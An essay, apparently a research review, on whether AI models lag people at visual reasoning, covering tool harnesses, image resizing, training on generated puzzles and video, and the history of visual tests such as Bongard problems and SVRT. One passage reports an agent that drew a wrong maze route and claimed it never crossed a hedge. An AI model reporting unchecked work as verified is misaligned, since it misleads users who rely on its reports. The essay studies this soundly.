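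More reasoning effort helped a great deal in one other setting. With the resizing and crops of *ResVision*, Kimi-K3's score on BabyVision rose from 58.1% at low effort to 80.8% at the maximum, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's rose from 69.1% to 77.8%. Perhaps reasoning helps only once a model can get the relevant detail out of the picture. That would explain why it helped so little on ActiveVision, although the tests and models differ in other ways too. The AllSpark Team varied effort only with the resizing and crops in use. Repeating the comparison without them would show whether the benefit of effort depends on them.

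### Tools

Tools helped more than extra reasoning did. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses that let a model write and run code, crop pictures and work on a question in many steps. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to the human score the tools closed.

| Test | Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | People | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
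| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5, Codex | 10.6% | 37.6% | 96.1% | 32% |
| ActiveVision | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2.4% | 24.7% | 96.1% | 24% |
| ActiveVision | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3.5% | 50.6% | 96.1% | 51% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 93.1% | 33% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 93.1% | 32% |

For Humanity's Sixth Sense, the last column is approximate because the model scores cover 388 of the 522 questions, while the human score covers all of them. The two models that Guo and colleagues ran in Codex gained less, 4.9 and 7.5 points. One of them, Astra, reached 59.3%, the highest score of any system on those questions.

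On ActiveVision, the gains depended on whether a short program could solve the question. The agents solved 43–66% of the questions about matching or comparing shapes, because code can cut out a template and compare it with each candidate. Of the 25 path-following questions, GPT-5.5 solved one, Opus 4.8 three and Fable 5 ten. None solved any of the five questions about counting closed loops in a tangle.

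Zhang and colleagues found that the agents often failed to notice when their code went wrong. One agent wrote a program to separate the hedges from the paths in a picture of a hedge maze. The program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, so it joined two openings that were not connected. The agent drew the resulting route over the picture and said it never crossed a hedge. A person who looked at the drawing would have seen the mistake. Agents can therefore use code for some visual tasks, but they still need to inspect images to check the code.

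On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the Claude Code runs used 12 to 14 times as much reasoning text as the runs without tools, while the Codex runs used one to two times as much. Claude Code's larger gains may therefore not come from tools alone. Extra reasoning by itself did little for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that tools caused most of the improvement, but nobody gave these models the same amount of reasoning with and without tools.

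### Why zooming repairs missed cues but not depth

Guo and colleagues sorted the failures by cause before and after the models had tools, pooling four pairs of model and harness:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread movement or the order of events | 83 | 52 | −37% |
| Missed the decisive clue | 154 | 110 | −29% |
| Wrong size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
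| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Took things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space | 102 | 101 | −1% |
| All causes | 944 | 759 | −20% |

The clues a model misses are often small. An enlarged crop gives such a clue more tokens, and looking again gives the model another chance to include it in the answer. With a video, the model can go back to frames it passed over.

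Depth is different because a photograph flattens the scene. An object's width in a picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera. A sign one metre wide at a distance of 10 metres therefore looks as wide as a sign two metres wide at 20 metres. If the model enlarges the picture to four times its width, both signs still match, and the extra pixels add no information about which sign is farther away.

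People judge depth from other clues, such as where an object meets the ground, where its shadow falls, what it blocks from view and how big such objects usually are. These clues may be far from the object, and a tight crop can cut them off. In one photograph, two actors in white costumes stand among other performers. Astra answered that both were touching someone, but neither was. Their outlines presumably met other people's in the picture, and a closer view of that spot would only show this more clearly.

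The tools repaired about 24% of the original depth errors, but roughly as many other failures appeared. Scores rose by about 31 points on questions about patterns, but by only about five on questions about spatial reachability, such as whether someone could touch a lamp post without moving.

Models may still be able to judge depth from flat pictures and clips. People answered about 95% of the physical and spatial questions correctly from the same material, so it contains most of the information needed. To use that information, a model needs a better way to infer depth from the whole scene, which cropping doesn't provide.

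### How much is interface, perception or inference

On BabyVision, better delivery closed about 55% of the gap between the four models and adults, and resizing alone closed 39%. At least half of the gap on that test was therefore an interface problem that developers could remove without changing the model. It can also be called a perceptual weakness, since enlargement makes up for what the encoder loses, but it doesn't have to be permanent.

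The sorted failures in Humanity's Sixth Sense allow a rough split of the gap. In Claude Code, tools closed about a third of it. Of the failures that remained across all four pairs, 59% were errors of perception, 33% were errors about what the scene implies, and 7% were errors of logic. If the remaining two thirds of the gap divides in the same proportions, perception accounts for about 40% of the whole gap, inference and logic for about 27%, and the interface for the 33% that tools closed.

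These figures are approximate. Another AI model assigned the causes, and the extra reasoning in Claude Code may make the interface share look too large. The categories also overlap. Tools reduced errors classed as inference by 29% and those classed as perception by only 17%, although one would expect a closer look to help perception more. The likely reason is that missed clues were classed as inference errors, though the model had probably not seen many of them.

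When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added correct descriptions to their VRIQ puzzles, GPT-4o improved only a little. That result doesn't extend to shapes, routes and depths that are hard to describe in words.

Perception seems to account for most of the remaining difficulty on Humanity's Sixth Sense, and much of that difficulty involves depth, direction and identity rather than small details. For line-following, none of these experiments can separate poor perception from losing one's place. A model that jumps to the wrong strand at a crossing may have misread the crossing, or read it correctly and then continued from the wrong point.

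### When the model writes code

Suppose a model writes a program that traces the ropes and matches people's answers on thousands of new pictures. Whether this refutes the claim that AI can't do the task depends on what the claim was about.

The fixed-task claim, that a named task will stay harder for AI, depends on which tools it allows. If the claim is about AI systems with their usual tools, a program the model writes to trace a rope counts, because the user gets the right answer and the model had to work out the method by itself. The program doesn't count if the claim is about the model's unaided vision, because it may take over the step being tested. For example, a script that separates colours and counts the connected pieces replaces the model's perception of them.

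Cropping is a milder kind of help than code because the model still has to recognise what is in the crop through its own encoder, much as a person using a magnifying glass still has to recognise what they see. Code that reads pixel colours as numbers bypasses the encoder. Han and colleagues allowed both on BabyVision without measuring them separately, but they did measure them separately on ARC-AGI-3. There, access to earlier frames and enlarged views raised the score from 70.1 to 94.1, and exact pixel colours added another five points. Most of that success therefore still depended on the model's own vision.

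The open-class claim is that people will always find visual tasks that are easy for them but that AI fails. Anyone searching for such tasks should test them on the best available system, including its tools, because a task that only a model without tools fails is little evidence about the limits of AI. The loop-counting and path-following questions in ActiveVision are better candidates, because the agents did badly on them even though they could use code.

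A test of whether AI's vision lags behind its other abilities should not count solutions that rely on code as visual reasoning. Coding is one of those other abilities, so a model that solves a visual task by programming may be using its strength in code to make up for weak vision. In VRIQ, for example, running code brought OpenAI's o3 level with people on realistic 3D puzzles but left it far behind them on abstract ones.

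The two kinds of success also differ in cost and speed. On ActiveVision, Zhang and colleagues report that an agent cost between $2.74 and $7.63 per question and took about 25 times as long as a person. This doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but a robot that needs 13 minutes to work out which cable leads to which socket would be of little use to the person waiting for it.

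## Training on generated images and video

Better tools and larger pictures help a model without changing it. Developers can also train the model on the kinds of task it fails. The main argument against a lasting gap relies on such training, and people were already making it in 2024, after GPT-4o failed a spatial puzzle meant for third and fourth graders:

1. A program can generate visual tasks in unlimited numbers.
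2. The program can also compute the correct answer to each one.
3. Models improve at a task when developers train them on such examples.
4. The improvement carries over to visual tasks that were not in the training.
5. Therefore training will close the gap.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to refute a fixed-task claim if the improvement reaches the human level, because developers can train on the named task itself. Refuting the open-class claim also requires premise 4, because its defenders can always pick a task that nobody has trained on. Even all four premises may not refute the lag claim, because programs can also generate and check problems in mathematics and code, so models may improve just as quickly there.

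### How a generator works

Take the task of following a line and listing the labels on it. A generator could work like this:

1. The program starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its later random choices, so the same seed always gives the same picture.
2. It scatters eight points at random and computes a smooth curve through them. It then adds two more curves as distractors.
3. It places the labels A to F at random distances along the first curve, and a few other letters along the distractors.
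4. It calculates where the curves cross. If two curves run almost on top of each other, or a label sits on a crossing, it starts again, because people couldn't answer such a picture.
5. It draws the picture and stores the labels in order.

The program uses the formula for the curve to sort the labels by their distance from the start, so it can get the answer without analysing the image. To make the task harder, the designer adds points, crossings or distractors in similar colours.

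Zhang and colleagues drew the diagrams for their rope test in much the same way, then used an image generator to redraw them as realistic scenes. They didn't train a model on these images, but their 17 programs could also make a training set, because each one draws a different picture for every new seed.

The redrawing could introduce errors, and while people can check 85 pictures for them, they can't check a million. If the image generator joined the wrong strands at 1% of crossings, it would get 18% of pictures of 20-crossing ropes wrong (1 − 0.99²⁰), and the stored answers would no longer match those pictures.

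Once there are pictures and answers, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a question several times and a program rewards the correct answers. Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *SPHINX*, had the model answer each question five times. In the standard form of their method, each answer gets a value

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward (1 if right and 0 if wrong, ignoring a small bonus for the correct format), and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If one answer out of five is right, m is 0.2 and s is 0.4, so the right answer gets a value of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

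If all five answers are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 2% of the time would get at least one right answer on only about 10% of questions (1 − 0.98⁵). Alam and colleagues mention this limit on their own training, and it would be severe for the ropes, which models almost never trace correctly. But a generator can also make easy examples, so developers can start with short lines and a single crossing, then add more crossings as the model improves.

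AI can also help write the generators. *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write the code for games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. A program then generates a sequence of moves, runs it through the game's code and writes a question about where the player ends up. The researchers still tested each game by hand.

Premise 1 is therefore true of examples but less clearly true of kinds of task. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied on more than 50 researchers and engineers to produce 300 generators. Each generator can make as many pictures as needed, but a new kind of task needs a new generator. This limit will matter much less if models become good at writing and checking generators without help.

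### The training experiments

Xu and colleagues ran the largest experiment. They trained nine open image and video models on 250 of their generators, using 5,000 examples from each, and held back the other 50 generators. The models answer by drawing, for example, a route through a maze. Programs scored the drawings from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Alam and colleagues trained models that answer in text, as did Tong and colleagues.

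The table separates gains on new examples of task types used in training (in-distribution) from gains on other task types (out-of-distribution).

| Study | Models | Training examples | In-distribution gain | Out-of-distribution gain | Gain on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 9 image and video generators | 1.25 million, from 250 task types | 0.401 on average (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.179 on average | 3–28 points on six tests (best model only) |
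| Alam and colleagues | 4 Qwen models | 32,000, from 20 task types | 11.4–17.1 points | 4.0–8.8 points | 0.3–2.8 points on average over eight tests |
| Tong and colleagues | 3 Qwen and InternVL models | 5,000, from 20 games | 6.3–7.2 points | 1.2–3.8 points | 1.9–2.7 points on average over seven tests |

Every model improved on average in every column, which supports premise 3. But none reached the human level, even on the types of task it was trained on. After training, the four Qwen models scored between 32% and 45% on the SPHINX tasks they were trained on. People scored 75% on the whole set, although those unfamiliar with such puzzles did markedly worse. On the 20 games used in training, the trained models scored 29–33% and people scored 85%. Xu and colleagues also describe their strongest model as performing far below people.

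These results don't show how far training can go. The text-answering models were small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Alam and colleagues say they couldn't afford to train larger ones. GPT-5 scored 51% on SPHINX without any of this training. A large company could start from a much stronger model and use far more data, but these experiments didn't test whether that would be enough.

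In *VisuRiddles*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought a small model closer to human performance by training it on generated puzzles. They made 20,000 puzzles with exact descriptions and worked solutions, then another 4,000 for reinforcement learning. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 24.6% to 46.8% on 1,000 questions, mostly from real riddles.

Part of that rise comes from sudoku, where the score went from 0 to 46%. Without the sudoku and one other group of formal puzzles, 800 four-option riddles remain. On these, the model's average score, weighted by the number of questions in each category, rose from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to about 45%. People scored about 62%. The training therefore closed roughly half of the gap, although people miss too many of these riddles for them to count as human-easy.

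The kind of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning alone added 4.8 points, worked solutions with exact descriptions of the pictures added 14.9, and the two together added 22.2. Reinforcement learning alone may have helped less because a model that can't see the pattern in a four-option question still gets rewarded a quarter of the time by luck. The descriptions show it what was in the picture.

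### How far the gains carry over

In the three experiments with held-out tasks, the average gain on those tasks was between 41% and 45% of the gain on the kinds of task used in training. The figures are probably this close by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring differ so much. Still, gains of this size on unpractised tasks show that the models learned more than task-specific methods.

However, the same people designed both the training tasks and the held-out ones. In SPHINX, the models improved most on Positional Count, a held-out task that involves counting small shapes inside, outside, above or below larger ones. The training included a similar task, counting objects inside one sheet of a stack, and Alam and colleagues suggest that this is why the models improved. On the other held-out tasks, three of the four models gained only 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the fourth gained 9.5.

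In one of those remaining tasks, the model must count the cells that differ between two coloured boards. Training made two models slightly worse at it, left one unchanged and raised the other's score by two points. The task resembles those in which Zhang and colleagues' models had to find differences between two panels, so the lack of transfer is some evidence against premise 4.

The best model trained in VBVR-Pro, a version of the open video generator Wan2.2, rose from 0.157 to 0.808 on the task types it had practised. Nano Banana Pro, a commercial image generator with none of this training, scored 0.480 on those. But on the held-out tasks, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.648 and the trained model scored 0.532. Three other commercial models without this training also beat the trained model there. So whatever went into the commercial models helped more on unfamiliar tasks than a million generated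 examples helped Wan2.2.

The two sets of tasks differed in difficulty, however. Six of the seven commercial models scored higher on the held-out tasks than on the others.

Transfer also differed by skill. Training raised Wan2.2's score by 0.48 on held-out spatial tasks but by only 0.24 on held-out perception tasks, which include counting and comparing. The gain on perception tasks it was trained on was 0.60. The weak transfer to held-out perception tasks is a problem for the argument, because exact counting and comparison are among the hardest tasks for models.

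The outside tests are a stricter check because other people designed them. On BabyVision-Gen, a version of the children's puzzles in which the model draws its answer, Wan2.2 went from 1 correct answer out of 280 to 35, which still leaves 245 wrong. Its score on V-ReasonBench, another outside test, rose from 10% to 38%.

Some of the transfer in models that answer in text may have little to do with vision. One of Alam and colleagues' models gained 6.9 points on both a mathematics test and a logic test, but only 0.6 points on BLINK and none on MMVP, which both test basic perception. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary mathematics problems with pictures gained 1.3 points on the ten held-out games, compared with 2.8 for a model trained on games. Nearly half of the transfer between games could therefore come from general practice at working through problems. However, when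 the researchers compared one model's answers before and after game training, its perception had improved in about 14% of cases and worsened in about 6%.

VisuRiddles has a small result to the contrary. Its generator covers seven of the test's eight categories, but the model also improved on the eighth, "Other", which includes fitting flat shapes together and finding patterns in written characters. Its score there rose from about 17 right answers out of 69 to 38, one of its largest gains. With 69 questions, the size of the gain is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

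### Whether the models use the picture

A model could improve by memorising common patterns in the questions. Xu and colleagues tested for this by changing the input of a trained model that alternates between text and pictures. Rewording the instructions left its score at 0.638, and flipping or rotating the picture lowered it only to 0.613. Removing the picture lowered it to 0.064, so the model was clearly using the picture.

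They also interfered with what the model produced on the way to its answer:

| Change to the intermediate steps | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Text removed | 0.533 |
| Text replaced with contradictory text, such as "right" for "left" | 0.530 |
| Picture corrupted with noise | 0.190 |
| Picture removed | 0.099 |

This bears on the language bottleneck, the argument that models fail because they put visual steps into words. Viveiros and colleagues had found models that mostly ignored their own intermediate images, but this model relied on its images far more than on its text. The comparison is somewhat biased toward images, since a noisy or missing picture probably differs more from what the model saw in training than a wrong word does. But a second experiment also suggests that the images matter more. When the researchers trained the model with meaningless placeholders in place of the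 intermediate text, its score hardly changed (0.629), whereas training it with only one picture instead of several lowered the score to 0.527.

### Which answers a program can check

Premise 2 is true of mazes, ropes and counts. It becomes less true as the question moves away from geometry:

| Example question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which opening does this path lead to? How many loops are there? | The plan from which the program drew the picture |
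| Which car is nearer? Would the sofa fit through the door? | The measurements in a 3D model of the scene |
| Will this pile of plates fall over? | A physics simulation, if the simulation is accurate |
| Who will be served next? Is she annoyed with him? | Agreement among people |

The second row matters because depth was the weakness that cropping and zooming did not fix. A program that builds a room in 3D has the exact distance to everything in it. In principle, it could also produce examples, with answers known to be correct, that target the errors of size, facing direction and alignment that Guo and colleagues found. Those errors were far more common than misread feelings and intentions.

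A designer could also generate social scenes, such as a queue of simulated people at an ice-cream stand. But the "correct" answer would follow from the designer's rules about how people queue. A model trained on such scenes would learn those rules even where real people behave differently, for example by stepping aside for friends or waiting for someone who is still choosing.

Developers can instead ask people for the answers, which is slower. If reviewers rejected drafts at the same rate as in Guo and colleagues' test, developers would need about 212,000 drafts to build a training set as large as the one for SPHINX. That would be expensive but possible for a large company, and training data can contain more mistakes than a test and still be useful.

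Another approach is to let AI models make the pictures and check the answers. *Genesis* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from an existing picture and question, then edits the picture so that the answer changes. For instance, it might add a cup to a picture of five cups, changing the count to six. It then makes variants with different lighting or backgrounds but the same answer. AI models plan and make the edits and do much of the checking.

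Training on these pictures raised the scores of three Qwen models by 15 to 19 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level MMMU. On BabyVision, the changes were +1.8, +4.4 and −1.6 points. On a test made by the same pipeline as the training pictures, the models gained only 1.4 to 1.6 points. It is strange that they improved so much less on this test than on MMMU-Pro.

The smallest model gained 17.9 points on MMMU-Pro but only 0.1 on MMMU, although both tests ask college-level questions about pictures. It may have become better at handling MMMU-Pro's longer lists of options, rather than at seeing. In either case, a large gain on an exam is weak evidence of how well a model does tasks that people find easy.

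Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of checking by taking a video generator already trained on their tasks and giving two copies further reinforcement learning on 50,000 examples. One copy received its rewards from programs and the other from a Qwen model that judged each video. On held-out tasks, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.377 with the programs and to 0.345 with the AI judge. AI judges are also inconsistent. When six of them graded the same videos again, they changed their scores on 55–93% of the videos, though never by more than 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1. They may therefore miss the small visual errors that the training is supposed to remove.

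### Reading clocks

Clock reading is a useful case because the task is narrow and examples are easy to generate. If t is the number of minutes after twelve, the minute hand has turned 6t degrees from the top and the hour hand 0.5t degrees. At 10:10, t is 610, so the minute hand has gone round ten times and stands at 60 degrees, while the hour hand stands at 305 degrees. A clock without a second hand has only 720 different readings, and a program can draw each of them in any style.

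*It's About Time* (2021) introduced such a generator, SynClock, with controls for the clock's design so that a model trained on its images could read real clocks. The resulting specialised model read 77–80% of the clocks correctly in three sets of images, one of which came from *The Clock*, a 24-hour montage of film scenes in which clocks appear. Training on generated clocks can therefore help a model read real ones. The model still misread about a fifth of them, although the task has a simple formula.

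General models remained bad at reading clocks for years afterwards. *Lost in Time* (2025), a study of clocks and calendars, found that no broad test of multimodal models specifically covered clock reading. Other researchers had by then produced a large set of generated watch faces, but developers did not yet have much reason to train on them.

Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, gave GPT-4.1 extra training on clocks. They suspected that models failed because their training pictures showed too few different times. Clocks in advertisements, for instance, very often show about ten past ten. The model improved, but tests on different clocks showed limits to how well it generalised. It may have learned patterns in its training clocks without learning how the two hands indicate the time.

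By late 2026, some researchers trusted general models enough to use them to check experimental results. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes a method for getting an image generator to draw clocks that show a requested time. To check the drawings, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read the time on each clock. They also used a specialised reader, which suggests that they didn't want to rely on the general models alone. The clocks came in 20 styles, including "a worn analog clock" and "a brass analog clock". Agreement among the readers on conventional clocks wouldn't show how well the models read odd ones.

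A 2021 prediction that AI would never read a clock would now be hard to defend, though one about clocks with unusual hands or distorted faces might have lasted longer.

### Variety, volume and rare concepts

For premise 4 to close the gap in general, models must transfer more of what they learn to new tasks as developers add more kinds of training task. More examples of the same kinds of task might only make a model better at those tasks.

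Tong and colleagues tested the effect of the number of games separately from the number of questions. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 4 games and another on 20, with about 5,000 questions in total for each. The copy trained on 20 games did better on outside tests. They also trained a larger model on up to 20,000 questions from the same 20 games, and its results on outside tests generally rose with the number of questions. But they compared only two numbers of games, so the results can't show whether adding another hundred would help as much.

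Xu and colleagues have a comparison with many more kinds of task. An earlier suite, VBVR, had 150 tasks and a million training examples. VBVR-Pro has 300 tasks and a quarter more examples. These are the results for the same video generator, Wan2.2:

| Outside test | No added training | Trained on VBVR | Trained on VBVR-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoThinkBench (mini version) | 25.7 | 30.7 | 52.9 |
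| V-ReasonBench | 10.2 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| MME-CoF-Pro | 24.8 | 34.1 | 48.4 |
| BabyVision-Gen | 0.4 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| RISE-Video | 62.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |

The paper concludes that broad coverage matters more than the number of examples. The small increase in examples can't explain differences this large. But the new tasks were also harder, so the gains might come from difficulty as much as from variety. A typical picture in the new tasks contained 80 coloured regions, compared with 12 in the older ones, and 47% of the new tasks required several steps of reasoning, compared with 7% of the older ones. On VBVR-Pro's own held-out tasks, the model trained on the newer suite scored only slightly higher than the one trained on the older suite, 0.532 against 0.486.

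There is also evidence that learning slows down badly as it goes on. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept appears in a model's training data with how well the model recognises it in pictures. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(examples)

Suppose b is 5, so each tenfold increase in examples adds five points. A model that gets 50% on a concept with 1,000 examples would then need a million examples to reach 65% and a billion to reach 80%. Most things in the world appear rarely in pictures on the internet, so by this rule models would stay poor at most of them for a long time. Models did worst on concepts that never appeared in the training data.

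The rule describes data that developers collect as they find it, where rare things stay rare. A program that generates images can make a rare task common in an afternoon, and going from a thousand tangled ropes to a million takes little extra work. The finding also concerns recognising what something is. Following a line may improve differently with more data, because once a model has learned to take one correct step at a crossing, it can use that step on any rope.

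However, someone has to think of a rare task before they can write a generator for it. The evidence on rare concepts therefore gives little support to a fixed-task claim, because its task is by definition already named. It gives more support to the open-class claim, because there are very many visual situations that nobody has thought of.

### Learning from video

Ordinary video might supply what generators lack. Nobody has to design a task or compute an answer, because each frame shows what happened after the previous one. When a woman walks behind a parked van and comes out on the other side, the clip shows that she still existed while hidden. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the frame more than distant ones, which gives information about depth that a single photograph doesn't. Video also shows people queuing, arguing and helping each other, without a designer having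 to write rules for their behavior.

VBVR-Pro tested several commercial video generators that had not received its training. On held-out tasks about moving and rotating things, the best of them, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.588, while the best commercial image generator scored 0.335. On held-out perception tasks, Seedance scored lower than the image generator Seedream 5.0 Pro, 0.538 to 0.744. These results are some evidence that video teaches movement better than exact detail.

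Video's advantage almost disappeared on the other half of the test, though, where Seedance scored 0.435 and the best still-picture model scored 0.424. These models also differ in size and in training data, which their makers don't publish, so video may not explain either result.

After training on the same tasks, which makes the comparison cleaner, the best video generator and the best model that alternates text with still pictures did equally well on those tasks. But on held-out tasks about movement and rotation, the video generator scored 0.763 and the other model 0.451. A model that generates every moment of a movement seems to learn something about it that transfers better to new tasks.

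These generators start with random noise and remove it in steps until a clear video remains. When Xu and colleagues looked at the intermediate steps for a maze, they saw several possible routes at once, and only the shortest remained in later steps. By contrast, a model that describes a route in words has to choose one turn at a time.

Video has weaknesses as training data too. Hardly any videos show someone tracing one rope through a tangle with a finger while reading out the labels. Learning to predict the next frame also gives a model little incentive to be exact. If it leaves out one of 106 coloured rings, it still draws 99% of them, but its count is wrong. Generators can readily supply examples where such a detail decides the answer, so developers will probably want to train on both video and generated examples.

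It is also unclear whether a video generator's knowledge would help a multimodal model that answers questions in text. VBVR-Pro measures what a generator can draw. A developer might train one model to do both, or let the text model call the video generator as a tool, but the gains in the table of experiments might not persist in either case.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Testing premise 4 properly requires one team to train the model and another to design the test afterwards. Suppose the first team has generators for 400 kinds of task. It would train four copies of the same strong model on 50, 100, 200 and all 400 kinds, with two million examples for each copy. A fifth copy would get the same amount of training on generated text problems, to measure how much of any improvement comes from general practice at reasoning.

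The first team then stops all training. The second team, which hasn't seen the list of generators, waits until then to design 50 new kinds of task that people find easy. It tests all five copies, the original model and a group of ordinary adults on these tasks.

In testing whether training carries over to new kinds of task, the number of kinds matters more than the number of pictures of each. SPHINX had five held-out tasks, and one model's gains on them were 16, 2, 5, 2 and 1 points. The average is 5.2, but it is uncertain by almost eight points either way because the tasks are few and the gains uneven, so the true average for tasks of this sort could be zero. With 50 tasks and the same spread, the uncertainty would fall to about two points.

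If scores on the new tasks climbed steadily from the 50-task copy to the 400-task copy and approached those of the adults, that would support premise 4 and weaken the open-class claim. People could still look for exceptions, but they would find fewer each time developers added generators. If the copies improved only on what they had practised, each new failure would need its own generator. People could then go on finding tasks that are easy for humans but that AI fails, even if developers fixed each one within months.

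The copy trained on text helps test the claim that visual reasoning will keep lagging. If it improved on the new visual tasks as much as the others did, the generated pictures would have had no benefit beyond that of the text. Even if all the copies trained on visual data improved, visual reasoning would fall further behind mathematics and code each year if similar generated problems raised scores in those subjects faster.

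## What happened to earlier tests

Nobody has run that experiment. But for decades researchers have published visual tests that people pass and machines fail, and later results on those tests show how long such gaps have lasted. The table covers seven of these tests. "Human level" means the average score of the people who took the test, where someone measured it.

| Test and task | Launch | People | Best score at launch | Latest score | Time to reach the human level |
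|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard problems: state the rule that separates two sets of drawings | 1970 | 47 of 99 | 21 of 100 (GPT-4o, in the first test of multimodal models, 2024) | 51 of 99 (2026) | 56 years, or 16 months after that first test |
| Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test: learn to sort pictures by a hidden rule | 2011 | 86% of rules learned, from about 6 examples each | 11 of 23 rules learned, from 10,000 examples each | Over 90% accuracy on all 23 rules, after training on thousands of examples (2019) | About 8 years with thousands of examples; not reached with a handful (2025) |
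| ARC-AGI-1: work out how one coloured grid turns into another | 2019 | 64.2% | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% | About 5 years |
| "Vision language models are blind": simple questions about lines and circles | 2024 | 100% expected, not measured | About 75% | Unclear | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 60% | Under 5% | 95.0% | Less than 18 months |
| BabyVision: children's visual puzzles | January 2026 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 82.0% without tools, 95.4% with Python (both second-hand) | Not reached without tools; 10 months with Python |
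| ARC-AGI-3: small video games with unexplained rules | March 2026 | 100%, by definition | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Not reached, or 6 months |

The scores from before 2026 are history, since they describe models that have had several successors.

### Sorting pictures by a hidden rule

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, or SVRT. Each of its 23 problems has two categories of pictures, all made of random closed curves. In one problem, the two shapes in a picture are identical in the first category and different in the second. In another, the categories differ in whether one shape lies inside the other. People sorted the pictures one at a time and found out after each whether they were right. They counted as having learned the rule once they sorted seven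 pictures in a row correctly.

The 20 participants learned the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after seeing about six examples on average. The best program needed 10,000 examples to get its error rate below 10% on 11 of the problems, and with ten examples of each category it did no better than chance. Some of its successes were also less impressive than they look. On a problem about whether a small shape was inside a large one, measuring the spread of the black pixels alone gave the right answer 91% of the time.

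Neural networks did better, but unevenly. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) reported that the standard image classifiers of the time learned many of the problems about position but did little better than chance on some that required comparing shapes. Related work from that year suggested that comparing shapes probably requires feedback, such as attention or working memory. Other researchers cited this work as evidence that networks without feedback couldn't learn to compare shapes at all.

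That conclusion was overturned in less than two years. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger network without feedback that reached high accuracy on all 23 problems. It needed 28,000 training pictures, compared with a million in the earlier work. The team first reported this result in *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019), with accuracy above 90% on every problem. The earlier networks had at most six layers, so the limit applied to small networks rather than the whole class.

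People still learned from far fewer examples. Funke and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair because people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience. The objection is much weaker for today's multimodal models, which were trained on an enormous number of pictures before the test.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave five such models the test in nearly its original form. They used Fleuret's programs to draw new pictures and showed each model between one and nine examples. All five did worse than people, and on problems with six objects, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Fleuret's programs still work after 15 years, so the SVRT is a good way to test newer models.

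### Bongard problems

In 1970, the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 puzzles, each with six drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state a rule that fits one side and not the other. For example, one side might show triangles and the other quadrilaterals, or one side might show shapes with a horizontal neck and the other shapes with a vertical neck.

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the puzzles to several models and to 20 people. The average participant solved about 47 of 99, and the best solved 68. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o solved 21 of 100. The Decoder's *Vision language models struggle to solve simple visual puzzles* presented this as a failure on puzzles "that most people can solve intuitively", although the average participant solved fewer than half. In the published version, GPT-4o solved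 25 and OpenAI's o1 solved 43, so o1 was already close to the average person.

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) then reported a score above that average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 puzzles by itself and 51 as part of a larger system, in which it suggests 12 possible rules for a puzzle and writes short programs to check them. For a puzzle about elongated and compact shapes, a program measures how round each shape is, and an automatic search finds the cut-off that best separates the two sides. If no program sorts at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the model judges the drawings in words instead.

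Models may also have memorised some answers, because Bongard's solutions have been online for years. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides of each puzzle, and Claude's accuracy barely changed (83.5% before and 83.8% after). But Claude was given the rule in that task and only had to sort drawings by it, so the check didn't test whether models recall the rule when they have to find it themselves.

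Wüst and colleagues found more worrying evidence when they gave o1 two extra tasks for each puzzle. It had to sort the individual drawings by the correct rule and include that rule in a list of suggestions. Of the 44 puzzles that o1 solved in at least two of three attempts, it passed both extra tasks on only 14. Someone who had found a rule by looking at the drawings could normally sort them by it.

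Similar total scores can also come from different abilities. The model o1 solved 16 puzzles that most people didn't, and failed 31 that most people solved. People did much better than the models on puzzles about spatial relations, where every model solved less than a quarter. On puzzles about geometrical concepts, such as convex and concave shapes, o1 solved about 77% and people averaged 54%.

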